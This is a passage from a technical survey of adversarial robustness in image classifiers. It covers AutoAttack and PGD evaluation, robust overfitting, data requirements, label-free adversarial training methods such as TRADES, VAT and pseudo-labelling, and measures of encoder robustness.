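Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The network gives that class a probability of 0.87, and the DLR loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every prediction the same, but it brings the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. The DLR loss is still −0.5, because the factor of 100 cancels.

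This happens with real defences. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and 40.22% under the four attacks together. On another network, with 79.28% clean accuracy, FAB found no errors, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%. Using different kinds of attack protects the test if any one of them fails.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released (87.14% clean accuracy) had 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, only 3 points less than reported. Its accuracies under the three gradient-based attacks were within half a point of one another. Square Attack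 was much weaker, with accuracy at 53.10%. These results support the conjecture that PGD comes close to the best first-order attack, at least for this network.

AutoAttack reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.50%, about a point below the reported figure. Square Attack, a black-box method, was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks, leaving accuracy at 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for either form of APGD. A black-box attack outperforming white-box ones is one of the warning signs of gradient masking, so this network may mask its gradients slightly.

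RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, ranks its entries using AutoAttack. A fixed test encourages designers to tailor their defences to it. The paper *RobustBench* explains that the leaderboard therefore also accepts results from attacks adapted to a single defence, especially when AutoAttack signals that the robust accuracy it reports may be too high.

Strong tests take a lot of computation. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps per image, a common recommendation. When PGD fooled the classifier, it typically took three steps, so nearly all the computation went into images on which it failed. On those images, PGD often cycles through the same few points on the edge of the box. With a fixed step size, each step depends only on the current point, so once PGD returns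 to an earlier point, it will repeat the same path forever. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack when PGD returns to an earlier point. For a large ImageNet classifier, this reduced the total from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million without changing the measured robust accuracy of 58.15%. Across twelve models, the reduction ranged from under 2% to 96%.

They also report that PGD with a fixed step size is often a stronger attack than APGD. One CIFAR-10 network had 62.02% accuracy under their PGD and 69.35% under APGD. But Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% for the same network using APGD with cross-entropy, so the comparison probably understates APGD's strength.

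### Computation and clean accuracy

Training with seven-step PGD takes eight gradient computations per image, so one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes 400,000, compared with 50,000 in ordinary training. Many later papers use ten steps, which raises the number per image to eleven. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a ten-step training iteration at only nine times that of an ordinary one, presumably because the attack steps need no gradients for the weights.

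Clean accuracy also falls. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD, a typical loss of 7.9 points. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. For most CIFAR models, Bunzel had no published figure for the exact design and used the figure for a related design. With exact matches only, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

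### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer seldom does harm, even after the network has memorised the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that longer adversarial training can reduce accuracy under attack. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout training. It peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, and fell to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. They called this robust overfitting and also found it on two other datasets and with one-step training.

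The simplest remedy is to stop training early, or to keep a copy of the network from when it performed best. With early stopping, plain PGD training had 43.2% error under attack, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a later method that balances clean and robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping alone could match nearly all the gains credited to newer algorithms. They chose the stopping point by accuracy on the test set, which makes the early-stopped figures slightly optimistic. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, did no better than early stopping, and larger networks overfitted too.

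Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that a large enough network can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new attacked data, under conditions such as well-separated classes. Their proof constructs such networks directly, so it does not show that training would find them.

### Perturbations outside the box

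Training on an l-infinity box protects mainly against changes inside that box. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply when the attacker's limit rose slightly above the 0.3 used in training. An attacker may instead be limited in the total size of all changes (the l1 norm) or in their Euclidean length (the l2 norm).

The two-input classifier from the previous section illustrates this. After one update, its weights were about (3.05, −0.82), and it classified the whole box around (0.3, 0.6) correctly. The worst corner of the box, (0.2, 0.7), changes each input by 0.1, a total of 0.2. An attacker who can change the first input alone by 0.2 reaches (0.1, 0.6), where the score is about −0.18 and the classification is wrong.

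Athalye and colleagues note that networks trained only on l-infinity examples have limited robustness to other kinds of perturbation. *Auto-ART* (2026) applies attacks in all three norms to ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and reports worst-case failures that a test in one norm would miss. Mądry and colleagues found considerable l2 robustness in their MNIST network, but they measured it with PGD, and Square Attack's later success against the same network is a reason for caution about that result.

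### The need for more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked how many training examples a robust classifier needs. They answered the question exactly, up to constants and a logarithm, for a simple artificial problem. Each example has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and *d* numbers given by

$$x = y\,\theta + \text{noise}$$

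The vector θ has length √*d*, so its entries have magnitude about 1. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ = *c* · *d*^(1/4), where *c* is a small constant. In high dimensions, the noise in each entry is therefore much larger than the signal.

A linear classifier with weights *w* = *yx*, taken from a single training example, is enough for ordinary accuracy. On a new example, θ contributes about *d* to the margin, while the noise contributes a term of typical size σ²√*d* = *c*²*d*. If *c* is small enough, the contribution from θ is larger than the noise, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that the error is at most 1% with high probability.

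An attacker who can shift every input coordinate by ε reduces the margin by ε times the l1 norm of *w*. This reduction is roughly εσ*d*, since the weights are mostly noise of size σ. In high dimensions σ is large, so the reduction exceeds the margin of *d* and the attack succeeds. Averaging *yx* over *n* examples lowers the noise in the weights to σ/√*n* and the reduction to about εσ*d*/√*n*. This is smaller than *d* only if *n* exceeds about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√*d*.

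The full proof confirms this estimate. A number of examples proportional to ε²√*d* is enough for a robust error of at most 1%. With fewer examples than a constant times ε²√*d*/log *d*, no learning method can do much better than 50% error. The requirement grows with dimension, even though one example always suffices for ordinary accuracy. Going from a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels to one of 224 by 224 multiplies √*d* by seven. The constants are unknown, so the result cannot be used to calculate how many photographs a real classifier needs.

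Experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Schmidt and colleagues' network classified nearly all attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images. The gap was small on MNIST. They explain this with a second artificial problem, where every input value is either +1 or −1. A classifier can then undo small perturbations by rounding, and a robust classifier needs no more examples than an ordinary one. Most MNIST pixels are similarly close to black or white, so success on MNIST is weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

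Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for similar artificial problems, extra examples can at first widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models. The extra data used to improve robustness need not all have labels, according to Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*.

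### The best results so far

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is a wide residual network from 2024 with a modification called MeanSparse. Its accuracy is 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The original network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% accuracy under the same attack.

Much of the progress came from more data and larger networks. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024, up from about 71%, still using ten-step PGD and TRADES. They trained on 300 million synthetic images from generative models, 6,000 times as many as in the CIFAR-10 training set, and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also trained many smaller networks to measure how robustness depends on network size, the number of images and image quality. By balancing these three factors better, they could match the earlier record with 20% less computation.

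On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% accuracy under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained network in 2020. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 47.60% for the transformer XCiT-L12. Doldo and colleagues measured 59.27% under 1,000-step PGD for a larger transformer, Swin-L, and 67.52% for MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Four of their five ImageNet results are within one percentage point of RobustBench's figures. The exception is probably MixedNUTS, since a mixture of two classifiers can be hard for plain PGD to attack.

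Size alone does not explain the gains on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives AutoAttack results for many RobustBench models on the same 1,000 images. XCiT-L12, with 104 million parameters, kept 49.6% accuracy under attack, while a convolutional network from 2023 with half as many parameters kept 53.6%. The two models differ in both design and training, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

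Bartoldson and colleagues predict that CIFAR-10 robustness will level off near 90%, however much computation goes into training. Even with unlimited data, they estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The estimate is uncertain because that is a billion times more computation than their largest run. But they found a similar limit in a small study of people. They showed participants images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated that about 10% of attacked test images no longer fit their original label. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one image that had started as a horse, but a classifier that agreed with them would be marked wrong because the test still uses the original label.

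## What the class label does in adversarial training

In the training loop of Mądry and colleagues, the attack uses the label *y* to compute the gradient that moves the pixels, and the weight update uses it to compute the loss on the altered image. The labels also keep the outputs for different classes apart, because different images carry different labels and a network that gave every image the same output would have a high loss. Adversarial training can do without human labels only if something else serves all three purposes.

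For the two-input classifier with weights (3, −1), the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the point (0.3, 0.6) is (−1.28, 0.43) for label +1 and (1.72, −0.57) for label −1. These gradients point in opposite directions, so the label only decides which way PGD moves the point. With the correct label, +1, PGD ends at (0.2, 0.7), which the classifier gets wrong. With label −1, it ends at (0.4, 0.5), where the score has risen from 0.3 to 0.7 and favors the correct label more strongly.

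The classifier already predicts +1 at (0.3, 0.6), so an attack based on this prediction would take the same steps as one based on the label. The same is true of any image that a network classifies correctly. Misclassified images don't matter when a tester counts errors, since the network gets them wrong without an attack. They matter more in training, because an attack based on the wrong prediction may move the image toward the right class and make the example easier. This could happen often early in training, when most predictions are little better than guesses. Even so, the direction is the easiest of the three to obtain without a person. Kurakin and colleagues' attack toward the least likely class worked without the true label.

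The network's prediction is a riskier substitute for the label when it is used as the training target. If the network classifies a cat as a dog and then trains on "dog", the update reinforces the mistake. And if every target comes from the network's current output, training does not prevent the network from giving every input the same output.

### Comparing an image with its altered copy

Robustness has two parts. The network must classify the clean image correctly, and its answer must stay the same throughout the box. Only the first part refers to the true class. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, built a loss from the second. They compare the network's class probabilities for an image with its probabilities for the perturbed image, and look for the perturbation that makes the two differ most:

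$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the list of class probabilities for *x*, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and positive otherwise. The hat on θ marks a frozen copy of the current weights, so the update changes the output for the altered image but treats the output for the clean image as fixed. Miyato and colleagues call the clean output a virtual label, so the method is called virtual adversarial training (VAT). Such losses are often called consistency losses.

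The full VAT objective adds this term to the ordinary loss on labelled images. Miyato and colleagues wanted to improve clean accuracy with few labels, not to make the network resist attacks. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with 4,000 training images labelled and the rest unlabelled, had 14.87% clean error with VAT and 18.56% when random perturbations replaced the adversarial ones.

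A PGD attack on this loss cannot start at the clean image, because the gradient there is zero. At δ = 0 the two lists of probabilities are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum. Miyato and colleagues therefore approximate the divergence near the image by ½δᵀ*H*δ, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. Within a Euclidean ball, the perturbation that maximizes this approximation points along the eigenvector of *H* with the largest eigenvalue. To find it, the algorithm takes a tiny random step away from the image, computes the gradient there, and rescales the gradient to length ε. Repeating this brings the direction closer to the eigenvector, but Miyato and colleagues found that one repetition was enough for their purposes.

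In the two-input example, *H* is a multiple of *ww*ᵀ, so one repetition finds the line along *w* exactly but doesn't determine which way to move along it. The divergence from the clean output is nearly the same at the harmful corner (0.2, 0.7), where it is 0.0198, and the harmless corner (0.4, 0.5), where it is 0.0191. The labelled loss is 0.744 at the harmful corner and 0.403 at the harmless one. The consistency loss penalises any change in the output, including an increase in confidence in the right answer.

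Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, describe how this can misdirect PGD. If the random starting point raises the probability of the predicted class, following the gradient of the divergence raises it further. In the two-input example, about half of all random starts would lead to the harmless corner. They instead attack the predicted class as if it were the true label, and use the KL divergence only for the weight update. This worked better in their experiments than attacking the divergence directly. So an attack benefits from having a definite class to move away from, but that class can be the network's own prediction.

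### The constant network and the labelled term in TRADES

A network that gives every image the same probabilities has a consistency loss of zero, the lowest possible value, for any attack and budget. Minimising the consistency loss alone therefore permits a useless solution.

TRADES pairs the consistency loss with a labelled loss that makes this solution costly. It comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, who split robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within the budget of the decision boundary, so that an attacker can change the answer. The loss has one term for each:

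$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(p_\theta(x),\, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The label appears only in the first term, which concerns the clean image. The attack in the second term is PGD on the divergence, started from the image plus a little Gaussian noise because the gradient is zero at the image itself. The weight β (1/λ in the original notation) sets how much consistency counts relative to clean accuracy.

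Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show that a constant classifier can have lower robust error than a perfectly accurate one. Inputs lie on the line from 0 to 1, which is divided into intervals of length ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every input correctly has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive has 50% natural error and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

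With ten equally common classes, a constant network does best by giving each class a probability of 0.1. Its labelled loss is then ln 10, or 2.30, and its consistency loss is zero. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on clean images has a labelled loss of 0.22. If an attack lowers this probability to 0.5 and raises the others in proportion, the divergence is 0.19, and with β = 6, a common setting, the total loss is 1.38. This is less than 2.30, so the useful network has the lower loss. If the attack lowers the probability to 0.3 instead, the divergence is 0.53, the total is 3.43, and the constant network has the lower loss. The labelled term therefore prevents collapse only if β is not too large for the robustness that the network can reach. Even fully labelled training can collapse when a network has too little capacity, as happened with the smallest MNIST networks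 of Mądry and colleagues, which gave every image the same class.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, raising β in TRADES from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. A wide network trained with β = 6 had 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under the same attack. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained had 87.3% and 47.0%. These two networks differ in more than the loss, and Rice and colleagues later matched TRADES by stopping plain PGD training early. Still, the comparison shows that training against an attack that never uses the label can produce a network at least as robust as training against one that does.

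Zhang and colleagues point out that the consistency term can also be computed on images without labels. The labelled term then offers much less protection against a constant output, because a flexible network can learn the right answers for the labelled images and give all other images the same output. Uesato and colleagues saw this happen when gradients flowed through both sides of the divergence on unlabelled images. The network learned to give those images a uniform distribution over the classes. Training accuracy was high, but test accuracy was close to guessing, even on clean images.

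Freezing the weights that produce the target, as VAT does, prevented this in their experiments. The constant network still has zero loss, but an update can no longer reduce the loss by moving the clean output toward the altered one. They describe this as an informal observation that may depend on their training setup.

Independent work by Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) supports this caution. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, they applied the consistency term to 500,000 unlabelled images alongside all 50,000 labelled ones from CIFAR-10. They let gradients flow through both sides of the term, and the network did not collapse. Freezing the target made no difference. The much larger number of labels may explain this.

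Adding a penalty on the entropy of the outputs, which is highest for a uniform distribution, reduced accuracy. As the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 3, clean accuracy on a smaller network fell from 81.5% to 19.1%, and accuracy under attack fell from 53.6% to 15.4%. The penalty rules out the solution in which every output is uniform, but not the ten in which the network assigns every image to the same class with certainty. A network that always answers "frog", for example, has zero entropy and zero consistency loss.

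Even without the penalty, the consistency term on unlabelled images added little. A wide network reached 56.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network, which used no unlabelled data. The same 500,000 images helped much more when each had a fixed class label.

### Pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier

A pseudo-label is a class that a model assigns to an image in place of a person. A good ordinary classifier needs fewer labels than a robust one, so a small labelled set can train the first and the first can then label data for the second. Uesato and colleagues call their version unsupervised adversarial training (UAT), although it still needs some labels. They tested three forms:

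- **Online targets.** The target for an unlabelled image is the network's current output, as in VAT, but the attack takes ten PGD steps instead of one.
- **Fixed targets.** An ordinary classifier, trained on the labelled images, assigns each unlabelled image a class once and for all. Standard adversarial training then treats these classes as labels.
- **UAT++.** The loss adds the consistency term of the online version to the fixed-target loss.

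The CIFAR-10 experiment used 4,000 labelled training images and 32,000 others with their labels removed. The experiment on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, used 1,000 labelled images and 60,000 with their labels removed. The table gives accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack, with perturbations of at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on SVHN.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
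| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| Labelled and unlabelled images, with UAT++ | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| The same images, all with true labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the unlabelled images gave about 94% of the gain that true labels would have given (the paper's own figure is over 95%). Robust accuracy was 51.9% with 2,000 labels and 47.7% with 1,000. Online targets alone improved on the labelled-only result by 12.9 points, much less than UAT++ did. A version of VAT with a single attack step scored 6.4 points below online targets, so a weak attack is as much of a problem without labels as with them.

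Carmon and colleagues' robust self-training is almost the same as UAT with fixed targets, but it uses the TRADES loss. The method has three steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to assign a class to every unlabelled image.
3. Train a new network with TRADES on both sets.

They kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and added 500,000 pseudo-labelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from web searches. The final network had 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, a PGD attack tuned against this network. The published TRADES network had 84.9% and 55.4%. The extra data also prevented the decline in robust accuracy late in training that they saw with the labelled images alone. An ordinary network trained on the same pseudo-labelled images reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% under attack, so the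 pseudo-labels improve robustness only in combination with adversarial training.

Both papers predate AutoAttack, and the choice of attack affects the size of the gain. Uesato and colleagues also trained on extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images. With 200,000 of these images and a network as deep as the one used for TRADES, UAT++ scored 5.1 points higher than TRADES under the 20-step attack. Under a stronger attack, which runs a separate search toward each wrong class, the lead was 0.8 points (53.35% against 52.58%). A network about three times as deep reached 56.30% under the stronger attack, and part of that gain comes from the depth.

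Certified accuracy gives better evidence that the unlabelled images help, because it is a lower bound on robustness that doesn't depend on any attack. Carmon and colleagues computed it by randomised smoothing, in which a classifier votes over many noisy copies of an image and a theorem limits how far a perturbation can shift the vote. At a budget of 2/255, certified accuracy was 63.8% with the unlabelled images and 58.6% without them.

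### How wrong pseudo-labels carry over

Suppose the ordinary classifier labels a picture of a cat "dog". The attack then searches the box for the image to which the network assigns the lowest probability of "dog", and the update trains the network to label that image "dog" too. The network learns the wrong class from the target, but it also learns to keep its label the same throughout the box, which is still useful.

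According to Uesato and colleagues, that lesson matters more for robust accuracy than the occasional wrong class. They split adversarial error into the error on clean images and the extra error from answers that change under attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified about 13% of clean CIFAR-10 test images and 54% of attacked ones, so 41 points of its error came from changed answers.

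They tested the idea by deliberately corrupting pseudo-labels. In each run, the network trained on 4,000 images with true labels and 16,000 with pseudo-labels. In one series of runs, they replaced a share of the pseudo-labels at random. Robust accuracy was nearly flat up to 20% wrong labels and fell by less than 10 points with half of them wrong. In the other series, the pseudo-labels came from ordinary classifiers trained on between 500 and 20,000 images, with error rates from 48% down to 7%. These mistakes are systematic, since such a classifier tends to confuse the same classes. Robust accuracy was still nearly flat up to 23% wrong labels, and at 48% it was 6.3 points higher than that of a network trained without the pseudo-labelled images.

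Clean accuracy was much more sensitive to label errors. When Uesato and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same systematic errors, each additional point of label error lowered clean accuracy by 0.78 points. This makes sense if the new network mostly reproduces the classifier that labelled its data. A network that copied a classifier with 23% errors could be at most 77% robust. Robust networks were far below that limit at the time, so the errors had little effect on their robustness. The best CIFAR-10 models now reach about 75% under AutoAttack, so the same pseudo-labels would limit them much more.

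The limit is not strict. When Carmon and colleagues trained with very few labels, the robust network was slightly more accurate on clean images than the classifier that had labelled its data. Errors can partly cancel, as in the artificial two-class problem of Schmidt and colleagues, for which both papers prove that the extra examples needed for robustness can be unlabelled. Each example in this problem is *yθ* plus noise. Averaging the examples multiplied by their pseudo-labels gives roughly (1 − 2*e*)θ, where *e* is the share of wrong labels. If a third are wrong, the average is a third as long as θ but points the same way, and a linear classifier depends only on the direction. Reducing the noise to the same proportion takes about nine times as many examples. Errors may not cancel for photographs, since a classifier that labels most cats as dogs has no errors in the opposite direction to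 offset these.

Carmon and colleagues compared pseudo-labels with true labels on SVHN, where true labels were available. They started from 73,000 labelled images and added 531,000 more. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels. Only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of less accurate ones.

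Labels can also be used to choose the training images. Most images in 80 Million Tiny Images do not belong to any CIFAR-10 class, so Carmon and colleagues trained a separate classifier, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and a million random images, to select the 50,000 most confident matches for each class. The gain in robustness almost disappeared when they used random images instead, and was close to the full gain when 80% of the images were selected ones. They also matched fully supervised training with only 8,000 labels for the pseudo-labelling step, but the saving in labels is smaller than it appears because they used the same images, which had been selected using all 50,000 labels.

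*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a variant of robust self-training that uses the ordinary model's output as the target for both the clean unlabelled image and its attacked copy. In TRADES, the target for the attacked copy is instead the robust network's own output on the clean image, and this target changes during training.

### Pretext tasks

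Human labels can also come from a different dataset. Carmon and colleagues list 57.4% accuracy under attack for a CIFAR-10 network that was first adversarially trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, compared with 55.4% for TRADES. That first stage could also use targets that no person provided.

Rotation prediction, described earlier, is a simple case. PGD alters the rotated image to increase the error in the predicted angle, and the network learns to predict the correct angle despite the change. The training loop stays the same, except that the angle replaces the class. A network that gives the same output for every image does badly because it predicts only one angle in four correctly. For this task, the angle provides a direction, a target and separation without human labeling.

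However, classification needs a different kind of separation. The task requires different features for an upright truck and an upside-down truck, but not for an upright truck and an upright cat. A network may well learn to recognise objects in order to tell which way up they are, but the loss does not require it. A perturbation that changes the predicted angle may also differ from one that changes the predicted class from cat to dog, so robustness to the first need not protect against the second.

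The early methods therefore kept class labels alongside the pretext task. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) added a rotation loss to supervised adversarial training, so the class label remained in the loss throughout. *Adversarial Robustness: From Self-Supervised Pre-Training to Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) moved the pretext tasks into a separate adversarial pretraining stage. That stage used no class labels, but the later fine-tuning for classification did. Any robustness of the final classifier is therefore a result of both stages, and accuracy measured only after fine-tuning cannot show how much of it was present before labels were used.

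### What a full replacement must supply

A method without human labels needs an attack direction that makes the model do worse. A loss that measures only how much the model's output changes has no gradient at the clean image, and from a random start it may produce a perturbation that makes the model more confident in the right answer. The attack works better if it moves the image away from something specific, or toward something specific that the image is not.

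The update needs a target that does not move with the attacked output. A frozen copy of the network, a pseudo-label assigned in advance and a rotation angle all provide one, but they differ in how much information they carry about the class.

Separation is the hardest requirement, because a constant network minimises any loss that compares only the outputs for an image and its altered copies and is lowest when they agree. The loss must either compare different images or use targets that already differ between them. For classification, these differences must also follow the class boundaries closely enough that a perturbation which crosses a boundary raises the loss. The identity of each image could supply these differences. The other images in the batch can act as negatives, as in SimCLR, and each gives the attack something definite to move toward.

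## When an encoder counts as robust

An encoder trained on image identities outputs a feature vector instead of a class, so an attack can only move the vector, not make the encoder misclassify an image. To judge whether the movement matters without using labels, researchers compare it with the distances between the feature vectors of different images. They can also add a classifier, but that requires labels.

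### From moved features to a wrong answer

Write *f*(*x*) for the feature vector of an image *x*. Its feature displacement is the largest distance that an allowed perturbation can move it:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{\delta \in S} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2$$

Now put a linear classifier on top, which gives class *k* the score *w*ₖ·*f*(*x*) + *b*ₖ. The lead of the true class *y* over another class *k* is (*w*ᵧ − *w*ₖ)·*f*(*x*) + *b*ᵧ − *b*ₖ, and the margin *m*(*x*) is the smallest of these leads. When the features move, the lead changes by the dot product of *w*ᵧ − *w*ₖ with the movement. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the lead shrinks by at most ‖*w*ᵧ − *w*ₖ‖ times the displacement. No allowed perturbation can change a correct answer if

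$$\Delta(x)\cdot \max_{k \neq y}\|w_y - w_k\|_2 < m(x)$$

Suppose the largest norm of a weight difference is 2. An image with a margin of 1.2 tolerates any displacement below 0.6, and one with a margin of 0.8 tolerates any below 0.4. If the encoder's displacement is 0.5 for both, the first image is safe and the second may not be.

A small displacement is not enough by itself, since an encoder that gives every image the same features has a displacement of zero. Displacement also depends on the scale of the features. Dividing all the features by ten divides the displacement by ten, but a classifier with weights ten times as large then gives the same scores as before, so the encoder is no more robust.

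Robustness depends on displacement relative to the distance between classes. Suppose there are only two classes and the two images above come from different ones. Their margins add up to 2.0, and since the weight difference has norm 2, their feature vectors must be at least 1.0 apart. The two tolerated displacements, 0.6 and 0.4, also add up to 1.0. In general, the inequality can hold for two images of different classes only if the sum of their displacements is smaller than the distance between their feature vectors.

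The inequality is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. If the weight difference is (2, 0), the second feature has no effect on the answer, and an attack that moves it by 5 leaves the margin at 1.2. A ten-class classifier on the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 has at most nine independent weight differences, so movement in at least 2,039 independent directions has no effect on its answer.

Nor can PGD prove that the inequality holds, because the displacement it finds is only a lower limit on the true one.

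### Three protocols that use labels

Most papers on label-free adversarial training report accuracy under attack after one of three procedures, often abbreviated SLF, ALF and AFF. In all three, the tester uses the true labels to attack the whole classifier, including the encoder. The procedures differ in how the classifier is trained.

| Protocol | Weights that change | Where labels enter | Question it answers |
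|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear probe (SLF) | Linear classifier only | Training on clean images | Does an ordinary classifier inherit robustness from the encoder? |
| Adversarial linear probe (ALF) | Linear classifier only | The training attack and the loss on attacked images | Do the features contain a robust way to separate the classes? |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning (AFF) | The whole network | The training attack and every weight update | Is the encoder a good starting point for supervised adversarial training? |

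The two probes can give opposite results for the same encoder. Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and the encoder has two features. The first feature equals the class, and an attack can shift it by 1.5. The second is half the class, and an attack can shift it by only 0.1. Training the standard probe on clean images by gradient descent from zero gives weights in the ratio 2 to 1, because the first feature differs twice as much between the classes. With weights (2, 1), the margin is 2.5 and an attack can reduce it by 3.1, which is enough to make every answer wrong. Training the adversarial probe on attacked images can give weights (0, 1), with a margin of 0.5 that an attack can reduce by only 0.1. Robust accuracy is then 0% with the standard probe and 100% with the adversarial probe.

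An adversarial probe can only reweight the features it receives. For ten classes on a ResNet-50, its training adjusts 20,490 weights and leaves the encoder's more than 20 million fixed. A high score therefore means that the encoder's features already contained the robustness in some form. The standard probe is a stricter test, since nothing in its training favours stable features. Kim and colleagues used a standard probe to obtain the 0.63% figure for an ordinary SimCLR encoder.

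Full fine-tuning is a different sort of test, because it is supervised adversarial training that starts from a pretrained encoder. Without pretraining, the narrower CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 43.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD. If the same network started from a label-free encoder and reached 46%, only 2.3 points would be due to the pretraining.

Even those 2.3 points might not come from the adversarial part of the pretraining. Testing this requires a second control that starts from an encoder pretrained without labels or attacks. A fair comparison also uses the same architecture, training attack and number of training epochs in every run. The stopping rule should be the same too, because early stopping can change robust accuracy substantially.

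### Measures that need no labels

A probe tests an encoder on one task, but a published encoder may be used for many tasks that its makers never see. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, proposed measures that depend only on the encoder and a collection of unlabelled images. They were concerned with attacks on a private classifier that a company builds on a public encoder. An attacker who downloads the encoder can alter a picture of a cat until its features resemble those of a dog, without needing access to the classifier.

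Their attacks are FGSM and PGD with the classification loss replaced by a distance between feature vectors. The untargeted version moves the features of *x* as far as possible from where they started, so it searches for the feature displacement. Like the attack in virtual adversarial training, it cannot start exactly at the clean image. The targeted version moves the features of *x* toward those of another image. A third version maximises the encoder's training loss over a whole batch at once.

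Since a raw distance means nothing without a scale, each measure compares it with distances between clean images:

- **Universal quantile.** The share of random pairs of clean images whose features lie no farther apart than the features of an image and its attacked copy.
- **Relative quantile.** The distance to the target that remains after a targeted attack, as a share of the original distance.
- **Breakaway risk.** The probability that an image's attacked features lie closer to those of another random image than to its own clean features.
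- **Nearest-neighbour accuracy.** The share of attacked images whose nearest clean image is still the original.
- **Overlap risk.** For a random pair *a* and *b*, with each attacked toward the other, the probability that the attacked *b* lands closer to the clean *a* than the attacked *a* does.

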